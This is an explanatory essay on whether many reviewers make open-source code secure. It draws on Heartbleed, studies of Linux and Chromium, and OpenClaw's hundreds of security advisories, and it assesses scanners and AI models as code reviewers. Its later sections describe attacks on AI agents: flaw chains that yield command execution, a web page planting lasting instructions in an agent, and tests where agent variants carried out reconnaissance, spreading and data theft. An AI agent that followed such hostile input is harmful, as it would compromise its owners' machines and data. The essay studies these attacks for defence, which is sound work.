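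The experiment is less decisive than it sounds. Its 88 inspections were divided among several arrangements, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also had to assume that every piece of code had the same density of defects, which they admitted was inaccurate. Inspectors of the same code often found completely different defects, which suggests that each missed a lot that others could see and favors having more readers. It is unclear why larger teams didn't then find more in total, though people may read less carefully when they know that three colleagues are reading too.

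Glass's limit also applies when several people read the same code. In the model with p at 0.2, the first complete reading cuts a bug's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, and the tenth cuts it by less than three. Many readers spread over different parts of a program would not reach this limit for a long time. The many-eyes argument therefore depends on readers spreading out, which volunteers have no particular reason to do.

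### Who the readers are

Meneely studied the Linux kernel, the programming language PHP and the network analysis program Wireshark in his 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, supervised by Laurie Williams. He counted how many developers had changed each file in the 16 to 24 months before a release, and checked which files later needed a security fix.

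| Project | Developers | Vulnerable files | Average developers per vulnerable file | Average per other file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 557 | 284 of 10,454 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| PHP | 84 | 44 of 776 | 6 | 1 |
| Wireshark | 19 | 67 of 2,541 | 6 | 3 |

In the kernel, 44.4% of the files that nine or more developers had changed were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the rest. The 44.4% comes from a small group, about 27 vulnerable files out of 61.

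Meneely suggested that a file may become less secure when too many developers work on it. But he counted people who had edited the code, not people who had read it, and the vulnerable kernel files had also gone through more than three times as many changes as the others. Important, complicated files probably attract more developers and also contain more mistakes. Another of his results fits Raymond's view better. Files where otherwise separate groups of developers overlapped were more often vulnerable, which Meneely took as a reason for such groups to work together more.

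Meneely and seven colleagues came closer to the question in a 2014 study of Chromium, because they counted reviewers. According to the abstract in RIT's list, they analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities that reached users. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after they allowed for file size. A high number of reviewers is therefore a poor sign of safety, though this doesn't mean that reviewers do harm, since a developer may well ask more colleagues to look at a change that seems risky.

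Their other main result was that files were less likely to be vulnerable when their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. Meneely and his colleagues named lack of security experience and lack of familiarity among collaborators as the key risks. In the model, experience raises p, which can have a large effect. Ten people who each have a 2% chance of noticing a flaw will all miss it 82% of the time, while one person with a 20% chance will miss it 80% of the time.

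Open code attracts new contributors as well as new readers. In a 2013 study, Meneely and others traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the 124 commits that introduced them over 17 years. Commits by developers new to the code were twice as likely to introduce one of these vulnerabilities. But in a five-year study of a Cisco networking product, Meneely, Pete Rotella and Williams found that larger teams and steady growth were associated with better quality later, while accelerating growth was associated with worse quality. Those were paid developers at one company, so the comparison with volunteers is loose, but OpenClaw's growth last winter was certainly accelerating.

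### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library of ready-made code that other programs use to encrypt connections to websites. In 2011 Robin Seggelmann, a graduate student, wrote a feature for it called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message along with its stated length, and the second sends the message back.

OpenSSL didn't check a message's stated length against its actual length. An attacker could send a nearly empty message, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive a reply padded with whatever was next to the message in the server's memory. This data was usually useless, but it sometimes included passwords or the server's private encryption keys. Communications of the ACM reported that one researcher obtained the keys after 2.5 million requests and another after 100,000.

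Stephen Henson, a core developer of OpenSSL, reviewed the code and did not notice the missing check, which later took only a few lines to add. The Register (2014) suggested that he and Seggelmann might be the only people who had studied the code before other software makers adopted it. The faulty version came out in March 2012. According to *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014), Neel Mehta and his team at Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014 while reviewing the source code. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it separately on 2 April by fuzz testing (sending a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what goes wrong).

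People disagreed about why Heartbleed took two years to find. Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, wrote that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL and none took the time to review the code after its release. On his account, c in the model was close to zero. Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, wrote in an essay that Zeus News linked to that security researchers had examined OpenSSL closely for years, publishing papers and reporting flaws. He added that any of them would have been proud to find this one, which would make p the problem in the model.

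Both may be right, since a researcher could know much of OpenSSL well and never open the heartbeat code. But Wheeler gives good reasons to think that blind spots mattered too. Several commercial tools that search source code for this kind of mistake missed the flaw, which he blames on OpenSSL's complicated structure. Ordinary fuzz testing missed it because a program that reads too much memory seldom crashes. Many developers also test mainly whether correct input gives correct results, and such tests could not have exposed it. A human reader would have struggled too, because the flaw was a missing check and no line looked suspicious.

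OpenSSL had hundreds of thousands of lines of code, as OpenClaw does, but only one full-time developer. It received about $2,000 a year in donations and earned most of its income from contracts, nearly all of which paid for specific work rather than general code review. More money would not have solved the problem immediately, because Marquess already had about $100,000 of signed contracts waiting until one of the few people qualified to do the work was free. OpenSSL mostly lacked people with the right skills, and the Chromium study gives the same reason to doubt that having many readers is enough to make code secure.

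Attackers don't seem to have read the code any more carefully than its users. Wheeler cites four large records of network traffic with no Heartbleed attacks before the public announcement, though he allows that someone could have made a few targeted ones. One of the worst known Heartbleed thefts, from the American hospital company Community Health Systems, affected an estimated 4.5 million patients.

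### How long flaws stay hidden

GitHub estimated in 2020 that a vulnerability in open-source software typically goes undetected for about four years, roughly twice as long as Heartbleed did. The estimate covers only flaws that someone eventually found, so it leaves out the ones that have stayed hidden longest. If people found OpenClaw's flaws at that pace, roughly four in five of those introduced in its first weeks would still be in the code a year later. The actual share is probably lower, because OpenClaw has had much more attention than most projects and researchers reported hundreds of flaws within months.

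Qu (2026) analysed 125,000 bugs in the Linux kernel and found that changes made at weekends introduced fewer bugs, but that those bugs stayed hidden for longer. Fewer people may be checking code at weekends, although the changes may also differ in kind.

Some evidence favors open source. *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality* (2011) describes two studies that compared defects in open and closed programs. Mockus and colleagues found fewer reported defects per line in Apache and in Mozilla, the project behind Firefox, than in closed programs. Paulson and colleagues concluded that open programs contained fewer defects because people found and fixed them rapidly.

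Both teams counted reports, and a low count may mean either that a program has few defects or that few people have looked for them. If the many-eyes argument is right, more readers will produce more reports. Many earlier security comparisons also covered only one package or a few, a weakness that Schryen set out to correct in *Is open source security a myth* by studying 17 open and closed packages.

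### What defenders of openness reply

Few defenders now claim that publishing code is enough to make it secure. Marquess told Communications of the ACM that the old saying is valid, but that the important part is "enough eyes". Visible code doesn't help, he said, if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it. Cohen would agree, but his remedy is to write less code, while Marquess wanted to pay for more people to work on OpenSSL, including at least six full-time developers.

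Another reply is that closed programs have the same problem. Dirk Hohndel, then VMware's chief open source officer, told eSecurity Planet that Linus's law still works, and that security suffers however software is developed because developers are mostly motivated by making something new work. F5 Networks, Citrix and other sellers of closed products built OpenSSL, which contained the Heartbleed bug, into their equipment. A security executive interviewed in CIO's *Why open source software isn't as secure as you think* said they had failed to examine it properly first. Apple's paid engineers shipped a comparable mistake in the iPhone's encryption code, which accepted certain invalid security certificates.

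The reply is fair, and the model applies to closed code too. An open project has millions of possible readers but can't make any of them read anything, while a company has fewer but can order them to read the dull parts and can hire people with security experience. Openness helped Mehta's team at Google find Heartbleed, because their method needed the source code and they could read OpenSSL's without asking permission. Codenomicon's method needed only a running copy of the software, so it could have worked on a closed program.

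All this evidence concerns honest mistakes. Someone who plants a flaw on purpose, as in the 2024 xz backdoor, can put it in a file that few people open and make the code look dull, which lowers both c and p.

Given the defenders' reply, the question for OpenClaw is how much of its code capable people have read, rather than whether people can read it. Users can't look this up, because GitHub shows a project's stars and forks, but nobody records which files people have read or how carefully. The best substitute is the list of flaws that readers have reported.

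## What reviewers found in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's maintainers published their first security advisory on 31 January 2026 and had published 602 by 15 May. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University sorted the first 470 by which part of the program contained the flaw. For a sample of the fixes, they also compared the code before and after to see what had gone wrong.

The first 73 advisories, up to 16 February, have been described as a coordinated audit, but the credits suggest many separate reviewers. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, checked who had found each one. His own company, AISLE, which sells AI security analysis, had found 15 with its automated system. The next most successful reporter had found nine, and 31 credits went to people outside the top six. Another 150 advisories followed in the last 12 days of February, while the maintainers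 were still merging fixes for the first batch, and 247 more came between the start of March and 15 April.

### Where the flaws were

| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | In the first 190 advisories | In all 470 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | routes messages and authenticates connections | 40 | 121 |
| Channel adapters | receive messages from chat services | 35 | 119 |
| Command policy | decides which shell commands may run | 46 | 77 |
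| Tool dispatch | turns the model's tool calls into actions | 40 | 69 |
| Container boundary | confines tools to the sandbox | 17 | 39 |
| Plug-ins and skills | installs and loads add-ons | 7 | 28 |
| Everything else | – | 5 | 17 |

The Gateway and the channel adapters account for just over half of the 470 advisories. The Gateway also had the most serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high. Only 11 advisories concern hostile text reaching the model's prompt, but prompt injection alone doesn't qualify for an advisory.

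The command policy had the most advisories in February but was third by April. Its share may have fallen because researchers had moved on to other parts of the program, since the counts in the table depend on where people looked as well as where the flaws were.

No owner was exposed to all of these flaws. The 119 channel advisories are spread over 15 adapters, an average of about eight each, so someone who used only Telegram and Slack would have been exposed to perhaps 16 of them.

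### The same few mistakes

Many of the flaws are variations on a few mistakes. A common one was in checking who may give the agent orders. Each of the 15 adapters had its own code for comparing a sender with the owner's list of allowed senders. Chat services generally give each account a permanent identifier and a name that the user can change. In 13 of the first 190 advisories, an adapter had accepted the changeable name as proof of identity. Telegram, Discord, Google Chat and iMessage were among the services affected. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function, audited once, would have prevented all 13.

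The Telegram adapter had an automated test confirming that it admitted people by username. Its developers considered this a feature, so the test passed while the flaw existed. When they fixed the flaw, they reversed the test, which now confirms that the adapter rejects such senders. OpenClaw's several hundred thousand lines of tests can only check for behavior that their authors thought was right.

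The effects of size and design are hard to separate here. Fifteen versions of an authorization check take more code than one and give developers 15 chances to make a mistake. But the extra code and the extra flaws both came from a decision to let each adapter's author handle authorization alone. A much smaller agent with three adapters and no shared check could have the same flaw in all three.

The command policy, by contrast, failed because OpenClaw tried to judge whether a shell command was safe from its text, which the shell didn't always interpret as the filter did. For example, a permitted program might be able to start other programs, or might accept a shortened option name when the filter checked only for the full one. Between 22 and 24 February the maintainers fixed three gaps of this kind as separate bugs. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that a command's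 text reveals what it will do. They recommend either making the filter work out how the shell will interpret a command or running permitted programs without a shell.

OpenClaw's sandbox used Docker to run its containers and passed settings to Docker without checking them. Anyone who could influence those settings could ask for a container with access to the rest of the machine. The fix made the program safer but longer, adding 691 lines and removing six.

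The researchers concluded that, overall, each layer of OpenClaw determined separately what to trust, usually assuming that its input came from a friendly source. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, examined 180 issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page and 162 Reddit posts. They too found many access control failures, and they describe the weaknesses as a recurring failure to separate trusted from untrusted parts rather than as isolated bugs. They did not test whether each reported weakness was exploitable.

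Flaws of this kind kept appearing after the first rush of fixes. The security tracker for NixOS, a version of Linux, lists one that let a WhatsApp group's identifier pass a check meant for specially trusted senders. It affected OpenClaw versions from 2026.3.22 until 2026.6.6. In late September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) described a missing authorization check in the Slack adapter, a high-severity flaw.

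### How three flaws became one serious one

Suwansathit and colleagues also found three flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together let an attacker who could influence the model take over the computer. Each came from an assumption that looked reasonable on its own:

- The code for outgoing messages accepted a server address from parts of the program that it should not have trusted.
- The code for the agent's tools assumed that the address would always be a safe one, though nothing enforced this.
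- The code for command approvals assumed that anyone allowed to run commands should also be allowed to change the rules about which commands need approval.

An attacker could exploit the first two assumptions to obtain the Gateway's access token, and the third to remove the restrictions on commands. The maintainers have fixed all three flaws.

A reviewer who read only one of these files would have found at most a limited problem. To see the danger, the reviewer had to follow a request from the model through the Gateway to the program that runs commands. The researchers point out that no part of OpenClaw checked that whole path either. This supports the critics' claim that nobody had the whole system in mind, but only indirectly, because the evidence comes from the code and not from the people who wrote or reviewed it. A small program can also contain a chain of flaws, but one person can more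 easily remember all of its parts.

Combinations of flaws also make severity ratings less reliable, because a rating normally describes one flaw by itself. There are about 17 million ways to choose three flaws from 470. Most of those combinations would be harmless, and many of the flaws were never in the same version, but no maintainer could have checked every combination.

### Severity and repair

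| Period in 2026 | New advisories | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 16 to 30 April | 65 | 4.3 | OpenClaw's total, less the earlier ones |
| 1 to 15 May | 67 | 4.5 | Zhang and colleagues' total, less the earlier ones |

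Steinberger wrote in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's website, that incoming reports had fallen significantly by the end of April. The number of published advisories had fallen only to about its early February level. These trends are consistent, since maintainers may publish an advisory weeks after receiving the report.

Zhang and colleagues could trace 446 of the 602 advisories to the faulty source code, which they needed for testing automatic code scanners. Of these, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The largest category, with 77 advisories, was authorization that an attacker could bypass.

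Serious flaws made up a larger share of the early advisories. In Fort's table of the first 73 advisories, nearly two-thirds of the credits were for critical or high-severity flaws, compared with a third of Zhang's 446. Researchers may have found the worst flaws first, or started with the parts of the program where a flaw would do the most damage.

The security firm Trail of Bits later audited OpenClaw under Patch the Planet, a program it runs with OpenAI, Steinberger's employer. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's September announcement, the auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. This is encouraging for software that had been getting several serious reports a week, though the summary does not include how many hours the auditors worked or how much of the code they covered.

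The causes were still familiar. Permissions didn't always carry over from one step of a task to the next, and some parts of the program had several internal names for the same thing. In other cases, OpenClaw checked one action or file and then used a different one. The auditors also found that a long-running agent could keep its access after its owner had withdrawn it, which is a particular concern when a single run can last two days.

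Evidence on repair times comes from individual cases and is mostly favorable. Fort wrote in mid-February, after a couple of weeks' work on the project, that the maintainers had already patched all 15 flaws AISLE had disclosed, though others it had reported were still open. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes an early flaw that let a malicious web page take control of the agent. The maintainers released a patch in late January, before the public disclosure on 3 February. Version numbers suggest that the WhatsApp flaw was in the program for longer, from March to June, but the delay may have been in finding it rather than fixing it.

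### Why the totals differ

Many OpenClaw flaws that have advisories also receive a CVE number, which identifies an entry in an international catalog of known vulnerabilities, but some never do. The tracking page *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* lists 401 CVE records for the npm package, and a count of everything published under the OpenClaw name totals 680.

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) cites public trackers that listed a little over 100 advisories in April, when the OpenClaw project itself had published more than 400. It also describes nine new entries in four days in March as the peak of disclosure, though the maintainers had averaged more than nine a day in late February.

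Totals can also be too high. A list kept by Corgea, which sells vulnerability scanning, includes entries titled "Duplicate Advisory", so a count of its entries includes some flaws twice.

GitHub maintains a central database of advisories from many projects, but its staff have reviewed only about 8% of them (23,563 of 288,604), according to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026). The security company Socket says GitHub does not automatically warn developers about unreviewed advisories for packages their software depends on. A flaw can therefore appear in the statistics without the people who need to install the fix hearing about it.

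The maintainers also reject many reports. Between 10 January and 30 April they received 1,309, or about 12 a day. They published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of 109 reports labelled critical, they published 14. Steinberger's examples of bad reports include a complaint that plug-ins can run code, which they are designed to do.

Maintainers have an interest in rejecting reports and wrote the policy that determines what counts as a flaw, but outsiders have found a similar share of weak reports. Akhond and his colleagues started with 358 GitHub issues labelled as security-related and discarded 178 because they did not describe a concrete security concern.

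### Whether attackers have used the flaws

*npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* reports that none of its 401 records is in the catalog of known exploited flaws kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, though eleven have a public exploit. The University of Toronto's notice likewise reported no confirmed widespread exploitation of the January flaw.

Attackers had targets, since Fort cited researchers who had found over 42,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the internet by mid-February. Some attacks have probably gone unrecorded, because home computer owners seldom have the logs to show how a password was stolen. Attackers may also have had less need to exploit flaws in OpenClaw itself, because they could upload malicious skills to its public registry.

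### Two readings of 602 advisories

Cohen's supporters can cite the advisories as proof that OpenClaw's early code was unsafe and that its developers had not reviewed it properly. Several of the flaws were easy to recognise once someone looked. The most serious flaw AISLE found was in the phone-call code, which let callers with no number bypass the list of allowed callers.

Defenders of open source can point out that outsiders found these flaws within weeks, for little or no pay, and that the maintainers then fixed them. Heartbleed, by comparison, stayed in OpenSSL for two years.

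The dates suggest that both bad code and fame led to the advisories. The first commit dates from late November, but the first advisory came at the end of January, the same week OpenClaw became famous. Fame attracted reviewers, as Steinberger acknowledges when he says, "Every CVE against OpenClaw is a career trophy." Reviewers would have had no such incentive to examine an obscure agent with equally bad code, and its flaws might still be there.

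A raw count of flaws found cannot rank projects by safety because it doesn't show how many remain unfound. Reviewers had found 602 flaws in OpenClaw as of May, which would be most of them if the project had 700 but would leave about 2,400 unfound if it had 3,000.

Overlap between reviewers can help to tell these cases apart. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples and seeing how many animals appear in both, and the same method works for flaws. If one reviewer finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *m* of them are on both lists, the total is roughly

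*ab* / *m*

If two reviewers each find 20 flaws and ten of those are the same, they have probably seen most of the flaws, which would total about 40. If they have only one flaw in common, the estimated total rises to 400.

Fort lists 75 credits for the first 73 advisories, so almost every flaw was credited to only one reporter. This small overlap suggested that many more flaws remained, and 529 more advisories followed within three months. The overlap was probably larger than the credits show, because nobody can report a flaw again after the maintainers have fixed it, and a maintainer may close a duplicate report without crediting its author. Some of the later flaws were in new code.

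A fairer comparison between projects would have the same reviewers spend the same effort on each. AISLE comes closest, since it used the same system on OpenClaw and OpenSSL. It found 12 flaws in OpenSSL, which Fort described as much harder work because experts had been reviewing and testing the code for decades. This supports the view that OpenClaw's code was in worse condition, but Fort did not publish the effort spent on each project, and AISLE benefits from publicizing both results.

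Reviewers also find many bugs in other projects when enough people look. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that dozens of the company's engineers, working with maintainers and AI models, found hundreds of bugs across 19 open-source projects in a week.

### Tests of OpenClaw's variants

Giving every agent the same tasks avoids the problem of unequal attention. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and five products that companies had built from it. The cases covered 13 kinds of harmful behavior, from searching a network for targets to stealing passwords, and the researchers recorded how often each agent carried them out. All six agents did badly, and on average, attempts to gather information about a system and its network succeeded more than 65% of the time.

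The most useful comparison keeps the language model the same. OpenClaw and Moonshot's KimiClaw both ran on the model Kimi K2.5, but they behaved differently:

| Type of attack | OpenClaw | KimiClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading to other machines on the network | 8.33% | 66.67% |
| Fetching outside tools and resources for an attack | 14.29% | 57.14% |

KimiClaw did worse even though its website blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the software around the model, such as how readily it continues a task through many steps. The samples were probably small, since 8.33% and 66.67% match one and eight successes out of 12, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

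The results also depended on the model. OpenClaw never completed an attempt to send data out when running on GPT-5.4-Mini, but it succeeded in 20% of attempts on Kimi K2.5. Some of the other products ran on still other models, so a ranking of all six would reflect differences in the models as well as the software.

The study doesn't separate the effects of codebase size from those of design, because all five variants are built on OpenClaw and the researchers did not measure how much code each one has. They also did not test NanoClaw. They tested whether an agent would carry out harmful requests, not whether its code contains flaws like those in the advisories, and an agent with flawless code could still follow a hostile message's instructions.

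Results like these also depend on how the testers configure the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger objected that the agents had administrator rights and no sandbox. His complaint about administrator rights is reasonable, but OpenClaw runs without a sandbox by default.

Variants of OpenClaw can add their own flaws. Waqas (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents*, described a network setting in NVIDIA's variant that let a web page reach the model server on the user's computer and plant lasting instructions there. Li and colleagues classified more than 50 variants and found that their developers had mainly changed security, how agents run, and where people install them.

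Even a complete list of advisories for NanoClaw would be hard to interpret because its codebase is so small. OpenClaw had roughly one published advisory per thousand lines of code, excluding tests. At that rate, NanoClaw's 3,000 lines would have about three. If reviewers had looked a tenth as hard, they would most likely have found none, even if NanoClaw had as many flaws per line as OpenClaw.

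## Whether machines can do the reviewing

One careful person would need about 1,667 hours to read OpenClaw's source tree. A computer can scan the same code overnight, so automated review might make up for the shortage of human readers, but somebody still has to work out which of the scan's warnings are real.

### Scanners that search for patterns

Static analysis means examining a program's code without running it. A typical scanner rule describes a risky operation and the check that should go with it. For example, a rule might look for code that adds a file name from an untrusted source to a folder's path without confirming that the result is still inside the folder. The scanner then reports every match.

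Recall is the share of the real flaws that a scanner reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws. If a program has 10 flaws and a scanner gives 40 warnings, 8 of them correct, its recall is 80% and its precision is 20%. High recall alone doesn't make a scanner useful, since one that flagged every line would have perfect recall.

Zhang and colleagues tested two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on OpenClaw. Semgrep compares code with templates, while CodeQL turns a program into a database and runs queries on it. The researchers also wrote ClawAudit, a set of extra rules for agent software, with a version for each scanner.

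Their test set, OpenClawBench, contains 446 OpenClaw advisories and the faulty code as it stood just before each fix. They left out 130 other advisories because they couldn't recover the fix, and 26 because the fix involved no JavaScript or TypeScript code to scan. They wrote their rules using only the 229 advisories published before 1 April 2026, then ran the rules once on the 217 published later, so the test measured whether the rules could catch flaws they hadn't been written to catch.

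| Scanner | Rules or queries | Recall, 229 earlier advisories | Recall, 217 later advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, standard | about 2,815 | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| Semgrep with ClawAudit | 47 more | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL, standard | 104 | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit | 30 more | 79.0% | 75.1% |

Even together, the two standard rule sets found only 68 of the 217 later flaws, or 31.3%. They were designed for ordinary web applications, which don't load skills or put folder names into a model's prompt. A few dozen rules covering these operations at least tripled each scanner's recall, and they worked about as well on the later advisories as on the earlier ones.

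The extra rules helped most with flaws that follow a recognizable pattern. In 15 of the advisories, OpenClaw followed a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, out of the folder it was supposed to stay in. Semgrep found none of these with its standard rules and 13 with ClawAudit. Incomplete denylists were much harder to find, and neither scanner found more than half of the 16 in the benchmark. A scanner can't detect a missing entry unless it has a separate record of what the list should contain.

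These recall figures are generous. Zhang and colleagues counted a flaw as found if the scanner reported anything in a file that the fix later changed, even if the warning concerned something else. They chose this test because fixes often move code around, and acknowledge that it may overcount detections. The task was also easier than it would be in practice, since the scanners received only the few files that each fix had changed.

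### Seven thousand warnings

The researchers then ran both scanners on the whole OpenClaw codebase as of 5 June, which had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files. Outside test files, Semgrep with ClawAudit gave 3,473 warnings and CodeQL with ClawAudit gave 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 warnings from each. In each sample, only three were true matches, meaning that the code fit the pattern the rule described, but not necessarily that an attacker could exploit it.

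Six of the 50 sampled warnings is 12%, but that rate can't be applied to all 7,229 warnings because the researchers spread their sample across the different rules instead of drawing warnings at random. All six matches came from narrow rules, and the broad rules that produced many of the warnings had none. The two scanners may also have flagged some of the same code. Even in a random sample, six matches in 50 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 24%.

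Scanning spares the reviewer from reading all the code, but the reviewer must then separate real flaws from false alarms. If each warning took ten minutes to judge, all 7,229 would take about 1,200 hours, or nearly three-quarters of the time needed to read the source tree. Ten minutes is only a guess, and a reviewer who knew the code well might dismiss many warnings in seconds. Even after judging every warning, the reviewer would have looked only for the mistakes that somebody had written rules for. Running just the narrow rules would avoid most of the sorting but miss more flaws.

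CodeQL, a standard tool, also could not finish 21 of its 104 standard queries within four hours each on a machine with 64 processor cores. One of the 21 searches for command injection, where a stranger's text reaches the shell, which is among the worst things that can happen in an agent. Such queries trace data through the whole program, and the researchers think an agent has more and longer routes to trace than the websites the queries were designed for. They caution that the result applies to their own setup and time limit. ClawAudit's queries finished in seconds or minutes, partly because many of them look only for a missing check in the surrounding function.

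### AI models that find real flaws

A language model can review code more like a programmer does. It can follow a request from file to file, work out what a function is probably for, and then run the program with hostile input to check a suspected flaw. Seeing the program fail spares reviewers much of the work of sorting real flaws from false alarms. In *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues argue that AI agents can also keep up the same level of scrutiny without tiring, but their paper doesn't measure this.

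*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from the US standards agency NIST, collected evidence from thousands of sources. In mid-2025, companies that had received 886 reports from the AI system XBOW judged 72% of them genuine. By May 2026, independent firms had confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Models that anyone can download caught up within months. In October, one system used DeepSeek V4 Pro to review a production codebase, and 94.5% of its reports were correct.

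The largest public tally is a dashboard from Anthropic (2026). By 2 November, its Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The published vulnerabilities include a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that let an attacker forge security certificates for any website, and one in the operating system FreeBSD that let a stranger run code on a machine without logging in. Anthropic also lists a critical memory error in OpenSSL, whose code experts had reviewed closely since the Heartbleed bug.

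The 94.2% may not apply to the 31,590 candidates the firms haven't reviewed, because Anthropic prioritizes the ones that seem most serious. The figure also includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that a project is unlikely to fix.

High precision also doesn't imply high recall, and nobody knows how many flaws the models missed. In May 2026, the developers of the file-transfer program curl announced that Mythos had found a single vulnerability in it. According to AISLE (2026), whose product competes with Anthropic's, its own system then found six more, including the oldest in curl's history, and the project later published 18 vulnerabilities with one release. The fact that a strong model had found only one vulnerability was therefore poor evidence that the code had no others.

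Finding flaws this way does not require a frontier laboratory. *TitanCA* (2026), from Singapore Management University and the government agency GovTech Singapore, describes a system of several AI agents that has found 203 confirmed vulnerabilities in open-source software, 118 of which have CVE numbers. Each stage filters out some of the false alarms from the previous stage.

### Who checks the reports

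By early November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the vulnerabilities, or 12%. Lbath and colleagues found that the share fixed varied greatly depending on how the reports reached the maintainers.

| Source of the reports | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep, selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
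| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

An unfixed report may still be correct. Some of the reports were recent, and the programs differ in the software they examine and the severity of what they report, so the table doesn't prove that careful selection gets flaws fixed. It is consistent with the argument in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, 2026) that as flaws become easier to find, the limit becomes maintainers' capacity to check reports and release fixes.

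curl shows what this is like for a small team. In 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues, only about 5% of the vulnerability reports it received were valid. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, gave an example in the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The report described a function that didn't exist and a crash that had never happened. In February 2026 he stopped paying rewards for reports.

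*curl up 2026 summary* (2026) dates the start of the next wave of reports, which it calls "high quality chaos", to about March. In a May post that Willison (2026) quoted, Stenberg said reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and were far better than before. Over several days in October, he received about ten a day. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and good ones take longer. Even at two hours each, ten reports would take 20 hours, and the team that assesses them has six volunteers, according to *curl 8.23.0*, a set of release notes and posts.

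The curl team refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, which Stenberg called possibly its best decision in a long while. In October it announced that it would handle reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that every key maintainer felt overloaded and that the project had to act to survive.

Stenberg still doesn't want to ignore the reports. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he wrote that they are usually accurate but much too wordy, and that real vulnerabilities endanger users no matter who finds them. The October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, including one found by Anthropic, the first that curl had rated high severity since 2023.

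After that, curl signed up for Anthropic's free scanning service. As Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, an automated email on 5 November reported 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low. By 14 November, Stenberg and his colleagues considered five of them vulnerabilities and almost all the rest ordinary bugs. In June, a security engineer spent a week working on curl with AI assistance, with a similar result. Stenberg received a list of 22 issues, and a week later one had been confirmed as a vulnerability.

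Five out of 45 is 11%, close to the 12% in the ClawAudit sample. But most of the AI's other findings were real bugs worth fixing, whereas most of ClawAudit's other warnings were about code with nothing wrong with it. Stenberg summarizes the difference in his slides: "AI is great at finding bugs. Still weak at understanding security context."

Maintainers quoted in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* are happier, perhaps because the company's engineers sort the findings for them. One maintainer's project had already had a professional audit and countless AI-written reports when Patch the Planet found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish. Still, another maintainer echoes Stenberg, saying that other AI reports are usually right about the bug but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project."

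### Agents reviewing agents' work

OpenClaw's maintainers also use AI to judge changes before merging them. Val Alexander, a maintainer, told GitHub that when a pull request comes from an AI, Alexander presses a button to have GitHub's Copilot review it and explain what each file does and how it has changed. A project that merges 500 changes a day needs some help of this kind. GitHub's article gives no figures for how many flaws these reviews catch, or how often a maintainer merges a change without reading it.

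The contributor may not have read the code either. Another maintainer, Vincent Koc, said that a good proportion of the first-time contributions they merge come from non-developers who had an agent write the code. These contributors know what they wanted the change to do but can't vouch for how it does it. Stenberg suspects that some of curl's contributors don't understand what their agents produced, and curl now allows each contributor only two open pull requests.

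If the maintainer then relies on Copilot's explanation, a change can reach users without any person having understood it. The maintainers tend to correct submissions themselves, which reduces this risk because it is hard to rewrite code without reading at least part of it.

A reviewing model may also miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. Suppose a coding model makes 100 mistakes but notices and corrects 80 of them as it works. A second reviewer that catches 80% of mistakes, independently of the first, would find 16 of the remaining 20. A reviewer with exactly the same blind spots as the coding model would find none, even if it reviews other people's code well.

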